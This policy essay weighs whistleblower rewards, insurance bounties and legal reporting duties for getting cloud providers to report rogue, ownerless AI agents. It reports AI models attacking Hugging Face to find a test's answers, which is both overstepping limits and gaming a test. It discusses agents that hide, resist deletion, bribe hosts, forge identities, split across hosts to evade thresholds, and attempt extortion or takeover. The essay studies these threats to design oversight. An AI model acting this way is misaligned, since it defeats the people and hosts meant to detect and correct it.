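The IRS, the American tax authority, runs a similar scheme for tax informants, generally paying them 15 to 30 per cent of what it collects with their help. According to its *Whistleblower Office Annual Report 2024*, it awarded $123.5 million in fiscal 2024 on $474.7 million collected, or 26 per cent. It opened 14,926 award claims that year. The IRS says that by July 2026 it had awarded more than $1.4 billion since 2007, on more than $8 billion recovered. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which polices derivatives markets, pays fewer people but larger sums. The 15 awards reported in Fuson (2026), *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower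 Awards Totaling Over $158 Million*, average more than $10 million each.

In August 2024 the Justice Department began a three-year pilot that pays whistleblowers from forfeited property instead of fines. It covers certain corporate crimes, such as foreign bribery, and offers up to 30 per cent of the first $100 million that the government keeps after compensating victims, provided that the total exceeds $1 million. This model is better suited to cases involving rogue agents, because investigators might find cryptocurrency to seize but nobody to fine.

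All these schemes depend on recovering money. The informant who helped the SEC with the subpoenas won an award but received nothing, because the agency had collected no money by the time of its final order.

### A reward for reporting smuggled chips

The proposal closest to a reward for reporting rogue agents is an American bill about smuggled AI chips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who tell the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, about illegal exports. The Senate passed it without objection on 20 May 2026, and the Congressional Record (2026) contains the full text.

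Informants could be of any nationality and could report anonymously, though they might have to identify themselves to collect an award. Officials would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, to open an investigation. If the information led to a fine, the informant could receive 10 to 30 per cent of what the government collected. Informants would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury, and officials could stop taking reports from anyone who had sent several non-credible ones. An employer that retaliated would have to reinstate the informant and pay double back pay and legal costs.

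Awards would come from a fund made up of fines from cases that depended on informants. *Issue Brief*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues that the programme would probably pay for itself. It notes that the SEC's scheme, on which the bill is modelled, has helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over the past decade. The office of Representative Kean, a sponsor of the House version, argues that the bill would encourage witnesses to speak out and shield them from retaliation.

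After the vote, the bill was going to the House for final passage, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. It was still pending there on 11 June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). The House appears not to have voted on it by early December. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

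Chip smuggling has a lot in common with the rogue-agent problem. The witnesses work in the same industry, the main harm is to national security, and the government cannot inspect every machine. Smugglers sell goods and break a specific law, so the government can fine them, but renting a server to an autonomous agent that pays its bills is not in itself an offence.

The bill's wording also has a gap that would matter more for agents than for chips. Its stated purpose is to reward tips that lead to fines or the forfeiture of property, but under its award clause informants receive only a share of fines. If a tip led officials to a warehouse of smuggled chips but to nobody they could fine, the informant would apparently get nothing. A law on rogue agents that copied this clause would often fail in the same way, because investigators could easily find machines and data without finding a culprit.

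### Insurance that pays the reward

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has proposed *fine-insured bounties* to guarantee that there is money to pay people who report offences. The law would set a fine for an offence and require anyone who might commit it to carry insurance that covers the fine. A person who proves an offence would collect the fine as a bounty. The insurer would pay even if the offender can't, so it would have a reason to check on its clients and charge careless ones more.

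Suppose the fine for losing control of an agent is $1 million, and an insurer estimates that a particular operator has a 2 per cent chance of losing control each year. The annual premium will be at least $20,000. If the operator installs a remote off-switch and has a person check the agent every week, the insurer might lower its estimate to 0.2 per cent and the premium to about $2,000. The operator would accept these safeguards if they cost less than $18,000 a year, and no government inspector would have to decide whether they were worth having.

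*The Goal*, a page from the Extinction Bounties project, proposes fining companies that train dangerous AI models. The fine would match the expected harm, and whoever first exposed a violation would collect the whole fine. *The Goal* argues that nobody in a secretive laboratory could then trust a co-worker, an intern or a boss, because any of them might be gathering evidence. The project describes its schemes as theoretical and lists collusion, false tips and chilling effects among their drawbacks.

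Insurance could not cover the largest fines. No insurer could pay a sum that matched the expected cost of human extinction, so any policy would need a limit, and the insurer would have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond it.

Smaller fines might be enough for agents on rented machines, and the insurance could also help providers notice when an agent had lost its owner. A provider could require proof of insurance before renting a server to an autonomous workload, much as car-hire firms do with drivers. If insurers required a person's signature at each renewal, the cover would lapse when the owner died or lost interest, and the provider would find out. But the scheme would miss agents that broke into servers, agents that posed as ordinary websites and agents on hosts in countries without the rule. Some countries would also have to change their laws, because their courts refuse to enforce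 insurance against fines.

### Who pays when the agent has no owner

If an agent has neither an owner nor insurance, its own wallet is the obvious source of money for a reward. A 30 per cent share of the $4.75 that Schneier's correspondent claimed to hold is $1.43. In the earlier example, the provider needed a reward of $110,000 even with full compensation for its machines. To fund that at 30 per cent, the agent would have to hold about $367,000, or about $2 million if the provider received no compensation. Investigators would also need the keys to the wallet, and the agent could empty it within minutes. If the money was stolen, the victims would have the first claim on it.

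A reward set as a share of the agent's wallet grows with the bribes the agent can afford, but too slowly to match them. If investigators confirm half of all reports, a 30 per cent share is worth 15 per cent of the wallet on average, while the agent can offer its host the whole wallet.

Developers usually have far more money than their agents. OpenAI could easily have paid for reports of its models' attack on Hugging Face, and expecting to pay would have given it another reason to contain its models. But someone has to trace the agent to its developer first, which Hugging Face had not managed when it disclosed the intrusion. A developer that expected a charge might not come forward as OpenAI did, so those that do should be charged less. The Justice Department already reduces some False Claims Act penalties for companies that disclose their own misconduct. Charging the developer of a model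 that anyone can download makes less sense, because the developer cannot know who is running it and cannot switch it off.

Even a very small levy on compute providers would bring in money every year, whether or not anyone caught a culprit. A 0.01% charge on Nebius's $27 billion contract with Meta would raise $2.7 million, enough for 24 rewards of $110,000. If companies could claim the rewards, the levy would also move money from providers that stayed silent to those that reported, at little net cost to the industry. But established companies would pay most of the levy, while decentralised markets and hosts abroad, where a careful agent would probably go, might pay nothing.

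Taxpayers could also fund the rewards. Everyone benefits when someone finds a rogue agent, and tax funding does not depend on a culprit who can pay. It would probably be harder to defend politically, because supporters of existing schemes stress that awards cost taxpayers nothing. Whistleblower Network News uses this point against the SEC, arguing that the agency saves the public no money by refusing awards. A legislature could also cut the budget while informants were still waiting for payment.

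The most workable arrangement is probably a mixed fund. Public money or a small levy would guarantee a fixed reward, and whatever the authorities recovered from wallets, insurers or developers would help refill the fund. The SEC already pays awards from a pool of past penalties, which held $318.5 million at the end of fiscal 2025, but each award still depends on what the agency collects in that case. A scheme for rogue agents would have to drop that condition. It would also need a new way to judge whether a report was correct, since a case might not end in a fine. A government team that had examined the machines could decide.

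### Who is allowed to claim

The SEC's scheme and the chips bill pay individuals, not companies. Under such a rule, a neocloud that reported a tenant would receive no reward, even though it would lose the rent and the machines. Its employees could claim the reward instead, which might put them in conflict with the company. If an engineer took a suspicion to a manager, the company could report first, and the engineer's own report might then no longer count as new information. The SEC reduces this conflict by sometimes paying a higher percentage to people who used their company's internal reporting system.

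The SEC also does not pay people who come forward only after investigators have contacted them about the matter. A reward scheme for reporting rogue agents should copy this rule. If a host could still collect a reward after investigators contacted it, it would have little reason to report earlier.

Compliance and audit staff face extra limits on rewards, which could affect a cloud company's abuse team, the people who deal with spam, hacking and other misuse by customers. The chips bill generally bars rewards for people who learned of a violation through a company's compliance work, its internal audits or a senior role in handling its legal violations. The SEC has a similar rule. Companies already pay these employees to find problems and need to trust them with what they find. If they could also collect from the government, they might let a problem get worse or report it outside the company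 before the company could fix it.

As worded in the Congressional Record, this bar would probably not stop an abuse analyst from claiming a reward for reporting a tenant, because it applies to people who do compliance work for the violator, and the analyst works for the provider. But if a new law made it an offence for providers to hide rogue agents, a provider that hid one would itself be the violator, and the analysts who knew most about the case might be unable to claim a reward.

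The bill's exceptions would not help barred staff much. They can claim once 120 days have passed since they told a supervisor or a senior legal or compliance officer, but an agent that was copying itself could be on many other hosts by then. They can also claim if they reasonably believed that reporting was necessary to prevent significant financial harm, but an agent that paid for its servers might not have caused any. The remaining exception applies when a company obstructs an investigation, and in most cases nobody would have started one. A law on rogue agents would need a waiting period of days instead of months, and an exception for danger to the public.

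Paying analysts for every agent they find would reward them for their normal work and give them a reason to invent cases. It would be better to pay the company when its abuse team finds an agent and the company reports it promptly, and to pay the analyst only if the company delays or withholds the report.

### Catching agents or bargaining with them

Some people object to hunting rogue agents at all, arguing that an agent that breaks out may not be hostile. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while looking for the solutions to a test, and agents that took over a data centre might likewise be trying to help other copies score well on their training tasks. If people treated such agents as enemies and deleted every copy they found, later agents would have more reason to hide and resist. These critics would rather contact the agents and ask them to return to their developer. In exchange, the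 developer would promise not to delete them and might set aside some computing power for them.

Bargaining with AI agents could encourage extortion. If people make offers only to agents that can threaten them, other agents have a reason to acquire the means to threaten people, such as biological weapons. An agent might also attempt a takeover first and accept the offer only if the takeover failed. Supporters of bargaining reply that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were not especially ruthless, and that the gains from a deal usually outweigh the risk. But criminals may run the most dangerous agents, using freely downloadable models without safeguards, and negotiating with those agents would probably not work.

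Rewards could make bargaining easier. Suppose that an agent values staying free at H and that being shut down is worth nothing to it. If p is the chance that someone reports it and the authorities shut it down, it will accept terms worth S when

S ≥ (1 − p)H

If rewards raise the chance of catching an autonomous agent from 5 to 60 per cent, the terms offered for its surrender need to be worth only 40 per cent as much to it as freedom, rather than 95 per cent.

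The terms must also be worth less than W, the value to the agent of never having escaped, or they would encourage escapes. Both conditions can hold only if (1 − p)H is less than W, but in that case an agent that judged its chances correctly would not have escaped. A safe offer is therefore most useful for agents that never made this calculation, such as those that strayed while pursuing a task or whose owner died. It does little about agents that planned their escape and expect to stay hidden. The argument also assumes that agents have stable preferences and believe people's promises, which may not be true.

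A reward scheme can leave officials free to bargain with an agent if it pays for finding the agent rather than destroying it. The provider would then receive the same sum whether officials deleted the agent, returned it to its developer or kept it running under guard while they tried to talk to it.

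## The case for a legal duty to report

Some people would require compute providers to report suspected rogue agents rather than pay them for doing so. A provider that failed to report one would commit an offence, as a bank does when it fails to report suspected money laundering. On this view, providers profit from renting machines to strangers, so they should pay for watching for dangerous customers. Similarly, an American factory that spills a large amount of a hazardous chemical must tell the authorities immediately and receives no reward.

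A duty would cost taxpayers less than rewards, and nobody could make money by staging a fake agent. If reporting is voluntary, a host that reports its tenants can lose customers to a competitor that promises discretion. A duty would bind every host, so none could lawfully make that promise. A host could also tell its other customers that it had no choice, which should reduce C, the cost of reporting.

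For some agents, the cloud provider and its staff are the only people the law could require to report. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a developer can restrict or withdraw a dangerous model after releasing it, but these methods stop working once people can download the model.

### How large the penalty has to be

With no reward, reporting pays only when dF ≥ V + C + (1 − k)L. In the earlier example, a company that receives full compensation for seized machines still gives up $80,000 by reporting. If the chance that someone discovers and can prove its silence is 5 per cent, the company must stand to lose $1.6 million before reporting pays. Without compensation, it must stand to lose $6.6 million. A company worth $800,000 cannot lose either amount, so the chance of discovery and proof would have to rise to 10 per cent with compensation, or 41 per cent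 without. Many companies obey the law without calculating whether it pays, but a duty also has to work on companies that make the calculation.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recount that few American banks complied with their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. That was a small sum for a large bank, so the penalty probably worked by persuading other banks that the authorities had started checking for compliance.

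A duty would also mostly shift costs onto companies rather than remove them. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. The 2024 federal budget gave $229 million to FinCEN, the Treasury office that receives banks' reports. The institutions' spending was about 178 times that amount, though it covered far more than reporting, and customers presumably pay much of it.

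### Attempts to make clouds identify their customers

Most proposals for compute providers have borrowed banking's *know-your-customer* rules, which require a business to establish who a client is before serving it. Egan and Heim wanted American providers to do this for anyone buying enough computing to train a leading AI model. The provider would check the customer's registration, directors and beneficial owners (the people who really control a company), watch for usage that didn't fit the stated purpose, and report high-risk customers to the government.

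In a footnote, they also considered an AI model that spreads like a computer worm and tries to acquire more computing. They suggested that checking whether each customer is a legitimate legal entity would stop it. But their scheme would have missed most such agents, because it covered only customers using at least as much computing as it took to train models like GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. The US government later chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in some of its rules. Heim and colleagues calculate that reaching this threshold takes about 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days. At the same rate per chip, an agent on one eight-chip server would need about 1,850 years to reach it.

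President Biden adopted part of the idea in an October 2023 executive order, which told the Commerce Department to require cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models. An order President Trump signed in January 2021 had already called for identity checks on foreign customers. The Department of Commerce (2024) combined the two in a rule it proposed in January 2024. The identity checks would have applied to foreign accounts of any size, so they could have caught a small agent. The proposal also included audits, red-flag notifications, and civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*.

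Critics thought the rule would do harm without achieving much. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF, a think tank that favours technological innovation, shared the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds. But it argued that collecting and sharing customers' details would create new privacy risks and make American clouds less competitive.

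*Governing Through the Cloud* appeared while Commerce was considering the rule. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend identity checks to domestic customers who used very large amounts of computing, because dangerous models could be developed at home too. They were more cautious about reporting, and in many cases would have had providers keep records and hand them over only when an existing law required it. That would help investigators trace a rogue agent after an incident but would not help anyone find one earlier.

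None of these proposals has become a binding duty. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made operators of large computing clusters identify customers who bought enough computing to train the biggest models. The governor vetoed it the next month. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, though the 2021 order survived. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the Commerce rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

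The idea still has powerful supporters. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, planned to renew his call in December for a law that would require cloud providers to screen customers developing AI and report questionable behaviour. His request suggests that the Commerce rule is not in force. Smith's main concern is Chinese access to American computing. Microsoft can also afford a compliance department more easily than a small neocloud can. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, includes customer identification in a wider plan to regulate a market that Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company dominate.

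### What the law requires in late 2026

American law does not require a compute provider to report an agent merely because it is rogue, and may forbid the provider to do so. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that offer storage or processing to the public from giving customers' records to the government without a legal demand. The Act makes exceptions when the customer consents, when the company is protecting its own property, and when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. A provider can therefore report an agent that breaks into its systems. If the agent is a paying customer that has harmed nobody, the provider may have no exception to rely on unless the customer's contract counts as consent.

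The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some protection from lawsuits when they share signs of a cyberattack. But DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that a stopgap keeps this protection in place only until 11 December 2026. Even if Congress renews it, the protection may not cover information about a tenant that has not attacked anyone.

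Other American legal duties cover only part of the problem. Providers may not serve people under US sanctions. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, once its implementing rule takes effect. Someone who actively conceals a federal felony can go to prison, but staying silent does not count as concealment. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers, but not the companies that host their models, to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days.

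Several bills in Congress deal with cloud computing, but they mainly target China. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let providers report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries without breaking the privacy law. A press release from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), describes this reporting as voluntary, but it also quotes the bill's other sponsor as saying that companies will have to verify their users' identities. The bill would apparently not cover an agent that kept running after its American owner died.

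The U.S. House of Representatives' January 2026 draft, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies*, would go further by requiring cloud providers to verify foreign customers and tell the intelligence agencies about those tied to certain foreign entities.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. It would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' use of restricted chips over the internet, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that senators from both parties have sponsored a Senate version.

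After the Hugging Face attack, lawmakers focused on AI companies and their models. One House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Another would set security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). At a Senate hearing in September, members asked how to hold developers liable (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

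As sponsors and reporters describe them, none of these bills would require a host to report a rogue agent. Like the chips bill, they will lapse if this Congress does not pass them, but lawmakers will probably return to the subject. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies and push for new rules.

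European law comes closer to imposing a duty. Under the NIS2 Directive, medium-sized and large cloud and data-centre companies must send an early warning of a significant security incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The largest can face fines of €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Services Act also requires hosting companies, including cloud providers, to tell the police promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unclear whether an agent that nobody controls can commit a crime. In Britain, larger cloud companies must report within 72 hours any incident that substantially disrupts their service. A bill introduced in November 2025 would extend the British rules to data centres and require a first notice within 24 hours.

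An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face could trigger the European and British incident rules, but a rogue agent that rents a server and disrupts nothing would not trigger them.

### How banks and online services report

Two American reporting duties show what a law for compute providers might require. Banks must file suspicious activity reports, and online services must report child-abuse material under 18 USC 2258A.

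| | Banks | Online services |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime, evades the rules or has no apparent lawful purpose | The company has actual knowledge of facts that point to an apparent offence |
| Duty to look | Yes, through customer checks and continuing monitoring | No |
| Deadline | 30 days from detection, or 60 if the bank has no suspect; a phone call at once if the matter is urgent | As soon as reasonably possible |
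| Recipient | FinCEN | The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit |
| Penalty | Civil fines; for wilful violations, up to $250,000 and five years in prison, or double in serious cases | For a knowing and wilful first failure, up to $600,000, or $850,000 for the largest services; more for repeat failures |
| Safe harbour | No liability to the customer for reporting, even if the report was voluntary | No liability for reporting, except for misconduct such as malice or recklessness |
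| Warning the customer | Forbidden | The statute does not forbid it |

The bank trigger is better suited to compute providers. A bank must report a transaction that makes no sense for the customer and that it cannot explain after looking into it, even if it has not identified a crime. A similar rule could require compute providers to report any autonomous workload for which they cannot find a responsible person after reasonable enquiries. The deadline would have to be much shorter than 30 days.

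The penalties in 2258A would be too low to make some hosts report. If the chance of discovery is 5 per cent, a $600,000 fine costs a silent company $30,000 on average, well below the $80,000 that the company in the example loses by reporting. Banks can lose far more when failures accumulate. In 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion and pleaded guilty to charges that included failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering.

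A safe harbour matters more for hosts than for banks because hosts know less about what their customers are doing. It would need to override the Stored Communications Act and protect the host from customers' claims for breach of contract. It should also require good faith, which the bank rule does not explicitly require. Otherwise, a company could report a rival's lawful agent without risk.

The ban on warning customers raises a problem for hosts that banks don't have. A host's easiest test is to email the account holder, but the agent may be the one reading the email, and it can leave if the message reveals a suspicion. Banks may ask a customer to explain a payment as long as they don't disclose a report. Hosts could similarly send every customer the same request for confirmation at regular intervals, so that receiving one would not be a sign of suspicion.

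Shutting the agent down warns it, or at least its copies. In a similar situation, a British bank that suspects it is handling criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for permission to go ahead, and it may treat seven working days without a refusal as consent. If hosts had a faster version of this procedure, investigators could watch the agent and look for copies before anyone switched it off. The host would need immunity for keeping it running.

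### Hosts that prefer not to look

If a company must report only what it knows about, it has a reason to avoid finding out. Heim and colleagues describe child-abuse laws as requiring compute providers to "detect and report", but Section 2258A explicitly does not require companies to monitor users or search for anything. Many large platforms search anyway, and they file most of the reports. A company that never searches can obey the law while reporting almost nothing. Under a similar duty to report AI agents, a neocloud could do the same by keeping few logs and telling engineers not to investigate paying customers.

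Courts have a partial answer in the doctrine of *wilful blindness*, which treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court required that a defendant believe a fact is highly likely to be true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A host that deleted its traffic logs after an engineer warned of an ownerless agent would probably meet both conditions, but one that had never kept logs would probably meet neither, because it would have no particular suspicion to avoid confirming.

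A host may also be ignorant because its employees each know different things. A billing clerk may know that a tenant pays in cryptocurrency, while a network engineer knows that the tenant's traffic never stops. In 1987 a federal appeals court held in a case against the Bank of New England that a bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. Not all courts accept this rule, so a law for hosts would have to include it explicitly.

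The bank rules avoid the problem by making it an offence not to monitor, and "reason to suspect" includes what a competent bank would have noticed. Requiring the same of cloud providers would intrude more on privacy, because a server may hold a company's unreleased product or a hospital's records. Monitoring might also reveal little. Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider can classify large workloads from billing and hardware data, but cannot verify their details without seeing the customer's code or data.

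The US Constitution also limits compulsory searches. If the government forces a company to search customers' files, courts may treat the company as the government's agent and exclude evidence that it found without a warrant. This is one reason 2258A leaves searching voluntary. Requiring companies to keep records of payments and chip usage is legally safer, since the Supreme Court upheld compulsory record-keeping by banks in 1974. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what customers store or to look for signs of illegal activity. But under the Act, companies do not lose their protection from liability merely because they investigate in good faith, so investigating voluntarily carries less legal risk.

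Identity checks intrude less than monitoring, and it is easier to prove that a company skipped them. A law could require providers to file a report whenever a customer failed to confirm within ten days that a named person was responsible for an autonomous workload. An inspector could then check the paperwork without having to prove what anyone suspected. But providers would have to store passports and home addresses, and some of the neoclouds described earlier could not keep one customer's information separate from another's.

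An agent could also pass the check by forging documents, paying someone to sign, or using a company that its owner had set up. Banks have long struggled with shell companies that hide who controls an account. FinCEN responded with a rule that made companies disclose their real owners, but in March 2025 it exempted those formed in the United States. Even an accurate register can still list a company after its only director has died.

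### When a gatekeeper can be made to work

*Gatekeepers* (1986), by the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, gives the standard account of when the law should recruit a private business, or gatekeeper, to stop someone else's wrongdoing. It names four conditions: ordinary penalties fail to deter the wrongdoer; the gatekeeper lacks sufficient reasons of its own to act; the gatekeeper can reliably prevent the wrongdoing, even if the wrongdoer tries other suppliers; and the law can make the gatekeeper detect the wrongdoing at a reasonable cost.

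Rogue agents easily meet the first condition, since nobody can fine or imprison an agent without an owner. They meet the second when the rent is worth more to the provider than the risk of staying silent. Whether they meet the third depends on where else they can rent. Even if every large cloud in the United States and Europe had to report, an agent could rent from a provider in a country without the rule. For the same reason, Heim and colleagues say, the success of their own scheme depends on countries adopting it together. Countries took decades to coordinate their banking rules, through an international body set up in 1989 that publishes common standards and lists countries that fall short.

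In a decentralised market, a law could apply to the people who own the machines or to those who run the website where buyers find the machines. But a duty to report would have the same problem as a reward, because few of these people would have anything to report. The law could instead forbid renting machines to unidentified customers, but this would ban much of what such markets exist to offer.

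Agents could also exploit thresholds. Egan and Heim describe how, when banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, customers split their deposits, a practice known as *structuring*. An agent could similarly spread itself across twenty small accounts at twenty hosts. Hosts could detect this by comparing records, but Egan and Heim warn that American competition law may restrict what rivals can share.

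Kraakman's fourth condition, that gatekeepers can detect misconduct at a reasonable cost, is the most doubtful. Hosts can check identities at a reasonable cost, but there is no evidence yet that they can reliably tell an ownerless agent from a lawful one. A duty to report is therefore easiest to defend when the host has strong evidence, such as a break-in or a customer nobody can find. Heavy penalties for missing weaker signs would give hosts a reason to report almost anything.

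### Leniency for hosts that report late

A strict duty can discourage a company that has already broken it from reporting late. Suppose a host ignores a suspicious tenant in January and reconsiders in July. If confessing brings the full penalty, the host will probably stay silent and hope not to be caught.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, propose that the state charge offenders who confess slightly less than they could expect to pay on average if they stayed silent. Offenders will then come forward, breaking the law will remain almost as unattractive as before, and the state will save the cost of finding them.

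Suppose the penalty for silence is $2 million and the chance of discovery is 5 per cent, so silence costs the host $100,000 on average. The host receives full compensation for its machines. By July it has earned $30,000 of its $60,000 hosting margin. Reporting then would cost it $50,000, made up of the remaining $30,000 of margin and $20,000 in reporting costs, before any charge for lateness. It will therefore report if that charge is below $50,000. The charge must also exceed the $30,000 already earned, or the host would have gained by waiting.

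A suitable charge exists only if dF is greater than V + C, which is also the condition for a fully compensated host to report on time. Leniency therefore cannot make a duty effective if nobody enforces it. The charge should rise with the rent the host has collected. The leniency offer, like a reward, should end once investigators have contacted the host.

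## How large a reward has to be, and what form it should take

The reporting inequality gives the smallest reward a government could offer to persuade a company interested only in money to report. An employee may also fear for their career or want to prevent harm, and economists disagree about whether a larger reward always brings more and better reports from people with mixed motives.

### Why the best reward can fall as reporting gets costlier

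The legal scholar Yehonatan Givati published a model of whistleblower rewards in 2016. In the model, witnesses suffer personal harm when they report, and a reward can tempt people to make false reports. *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) summarises the results. If the risk of false reports is low enough, paying informants enforces the law better than policing does. As the personal harm from reporting grows, the best reward size first rises and then falls.

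It rises because people with more to lose need more money. It probably falls because a very large reward attracts too many false reports, as a simpler, invented example can show. Suppose that the engineers who might notice a rogue agent would lose different amounts by reporting it, spread evenly between zero and c. A reward of R then persuades a share R/c of them, up to all of them. If a correct report is worth B to the public and false reports cost it aR², the public's average gain is

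G = B(R/c) − aR²

This is largest when R is B/(2ac) or c, whichever is smaller. Suppose B is $1 million and false reports cost $125,000 when the reward is $100,000. The best reward is then $100,000 if c is $100,000, and $200,000 if c is $200,000. But if c is $400,000, the best reward drops to $100,000, which persuades only a quarter of the engineers. A larger reward would persuade more of them, but the extra false reports would cost more than the extra correct ones are worth.

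In this example, the public gains more if reporting is made less risky as well as rewarded. If legal protection cut c from $400,000 to $200,000, the public's gain would rise from $125,000 to $500,000. Tougher penalties for fabricated reports would also help, by reducing a. Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino, in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, similarly conclude that when retaliation is severe, rewards should be larger and penalties for fraudulent reports tougher.

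Givati's *Of Snitches and Riches* describes a later model in which the reward always rises with the personal cost of reporting. The government in this model wants to deter an offence as cheaply as possible, so it cannot accept fewer reports when that personal cost is high. The model also implies that minor offences may need larger rewards than serious ones, because their lighter penalties deter offenders only if exposure is more likely. The same would apply to a small host with little to lose. If silence earns a host $60,000 and exposure would cost it $800,000, a 7.5 per cent chance of exposure is enough to deter it. If exposure would cost it only $200,000, the chance has to be 30 per cent, and its employees would need a larger reward.

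### What happened when American courts raised the rewards

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides the strongest evidence on real whistleblowers. It covers 5,138 suits filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. During that period, three regional appeals courts made such suits more lucrative. A 1994 ruling limited the government's power over settlements, one in 2002 let awards exceed the sum in the original complaint, and one in 2007 allowed penalties far larger than the government's loss. Each ruling bound only the courts in its own region, so the researchers could compare changes there with changes elsewhere.

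Courts in the affected regions received 6.9 per cent more suits. The Justice Department investigated the average suit for 36.5 per cent longer. The share of suits it joined rose by about 3 per cent, as did the share that ended in a settlement. If the extra money had mainly attracted people with weak cases, those shares should have fallen. But the rulings changed the rules in different ways, so the results don't show how many more reports an extra $100,000 would produce.

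The study also gives a rough idea of what a reward has to make up for. The average whistleblower could expect about $140,000, which is an 18.5 per cent chance of a settlement multiplied by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20 per cent share. Those who succeeded waited an average of four years for the money. Whistleblowers' annual incomes were up to $6,500, or 8.6 per cent, lower than those of similar colleagues. The study may understate this loss because it estimates earnings from the median income of each person's neighbourhood, and people who lose income don't always move.

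A cloud engineer could lose more. One who earned $200,000, spent a year out of work and then earned 8.6 per cent less for ten years would lose $372,000. If investigators confirmed only half of such reports, the reward would have to be $744,000 to cover the loss. Many engineers would lose less, because they may be reporting only a customer, whereas whistleblowers under the Act accuse a company, often their own employer.

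In *Privatizing Plaintiffs*, Nguyen and Perez (2018) found no increase in the number of suits, and no change in their quality, when states strengthened their own false-claims laws between 2004 and 2016. The study covered fraud against Medicaid, a health programme that the states and the federal government fund jointly. If the two split the cost equally, adding a state reward to the federal one might raise a whistleblower's share of the total recovery from 10 to 20 per cent. Nguyen and Perez conclude that potential whistleblowers lack the ability to find and pursue cases, and that more money doesn't solve this. They also acknowledge that changes to these laws get little publicity, so some people may not have known about the larger rewards.

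These findings can both be right, because a larger reward may persuade people to report good evidence they already have, but it cannot give them evidence they lack. A billing clerk who sees only a cryptocurrency payment would have little more to report for $1 million than for $100,000.

South Korea's competition authority has raised its maximum reward for exposing a cartel several times. According to Nyreröd and Spagnolo, the limit was $19,000 in 2002 and rose to $94,000 the next year because too few people were reporting. It reached about $1 million in 2005 and $2.8 million in 2012. These increases show that officials expected larger rewards to help, but not whether the rewards did help.

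### Small rewards and moral motives

Payment can weaken a person's moral reasons for reporting, an effect that psychologists call *crowding out*. Feldman and Lobel (2010) tested for this effect in *The incentives matrix* by asking people how they would respond to wrongdoing at work under different laws. A $1,000 reward made people slightly less willing to report, while a $1 million reward made them more willing. Among people who felt no moral duty to report, a low reward was less effective than legal protection alone or a legal duty. Most respondents did not regard reporting for a small sum as good citizenship, and the sum was too small to persuade them by itself.

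Fiorin, in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, found a similar effect outside the laboratory. Staff of the Afghan education ministry could report absent colleagues in confidence. Among those who had seen examples of the penalties absentees might face, 15 per cent reported someone when offered no money, and fewer did when offered a tiny payment of about $1.30. Fiorin concludes that the staff wanted less absence but disliked taking money for harming colleagues. An engineer who reports an agent with no owner harms no colleague, so the effect may be weaker at cloud providers. It could be stronger if the report also exposed a manager who had ignored the agent for months.

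*Hijacking the Moral Imperative* (Berger, Perreault and Wainberg, 2017) also found experimentally that a reward scheme can produce less reporting than no scheme, but only in certain contexts.

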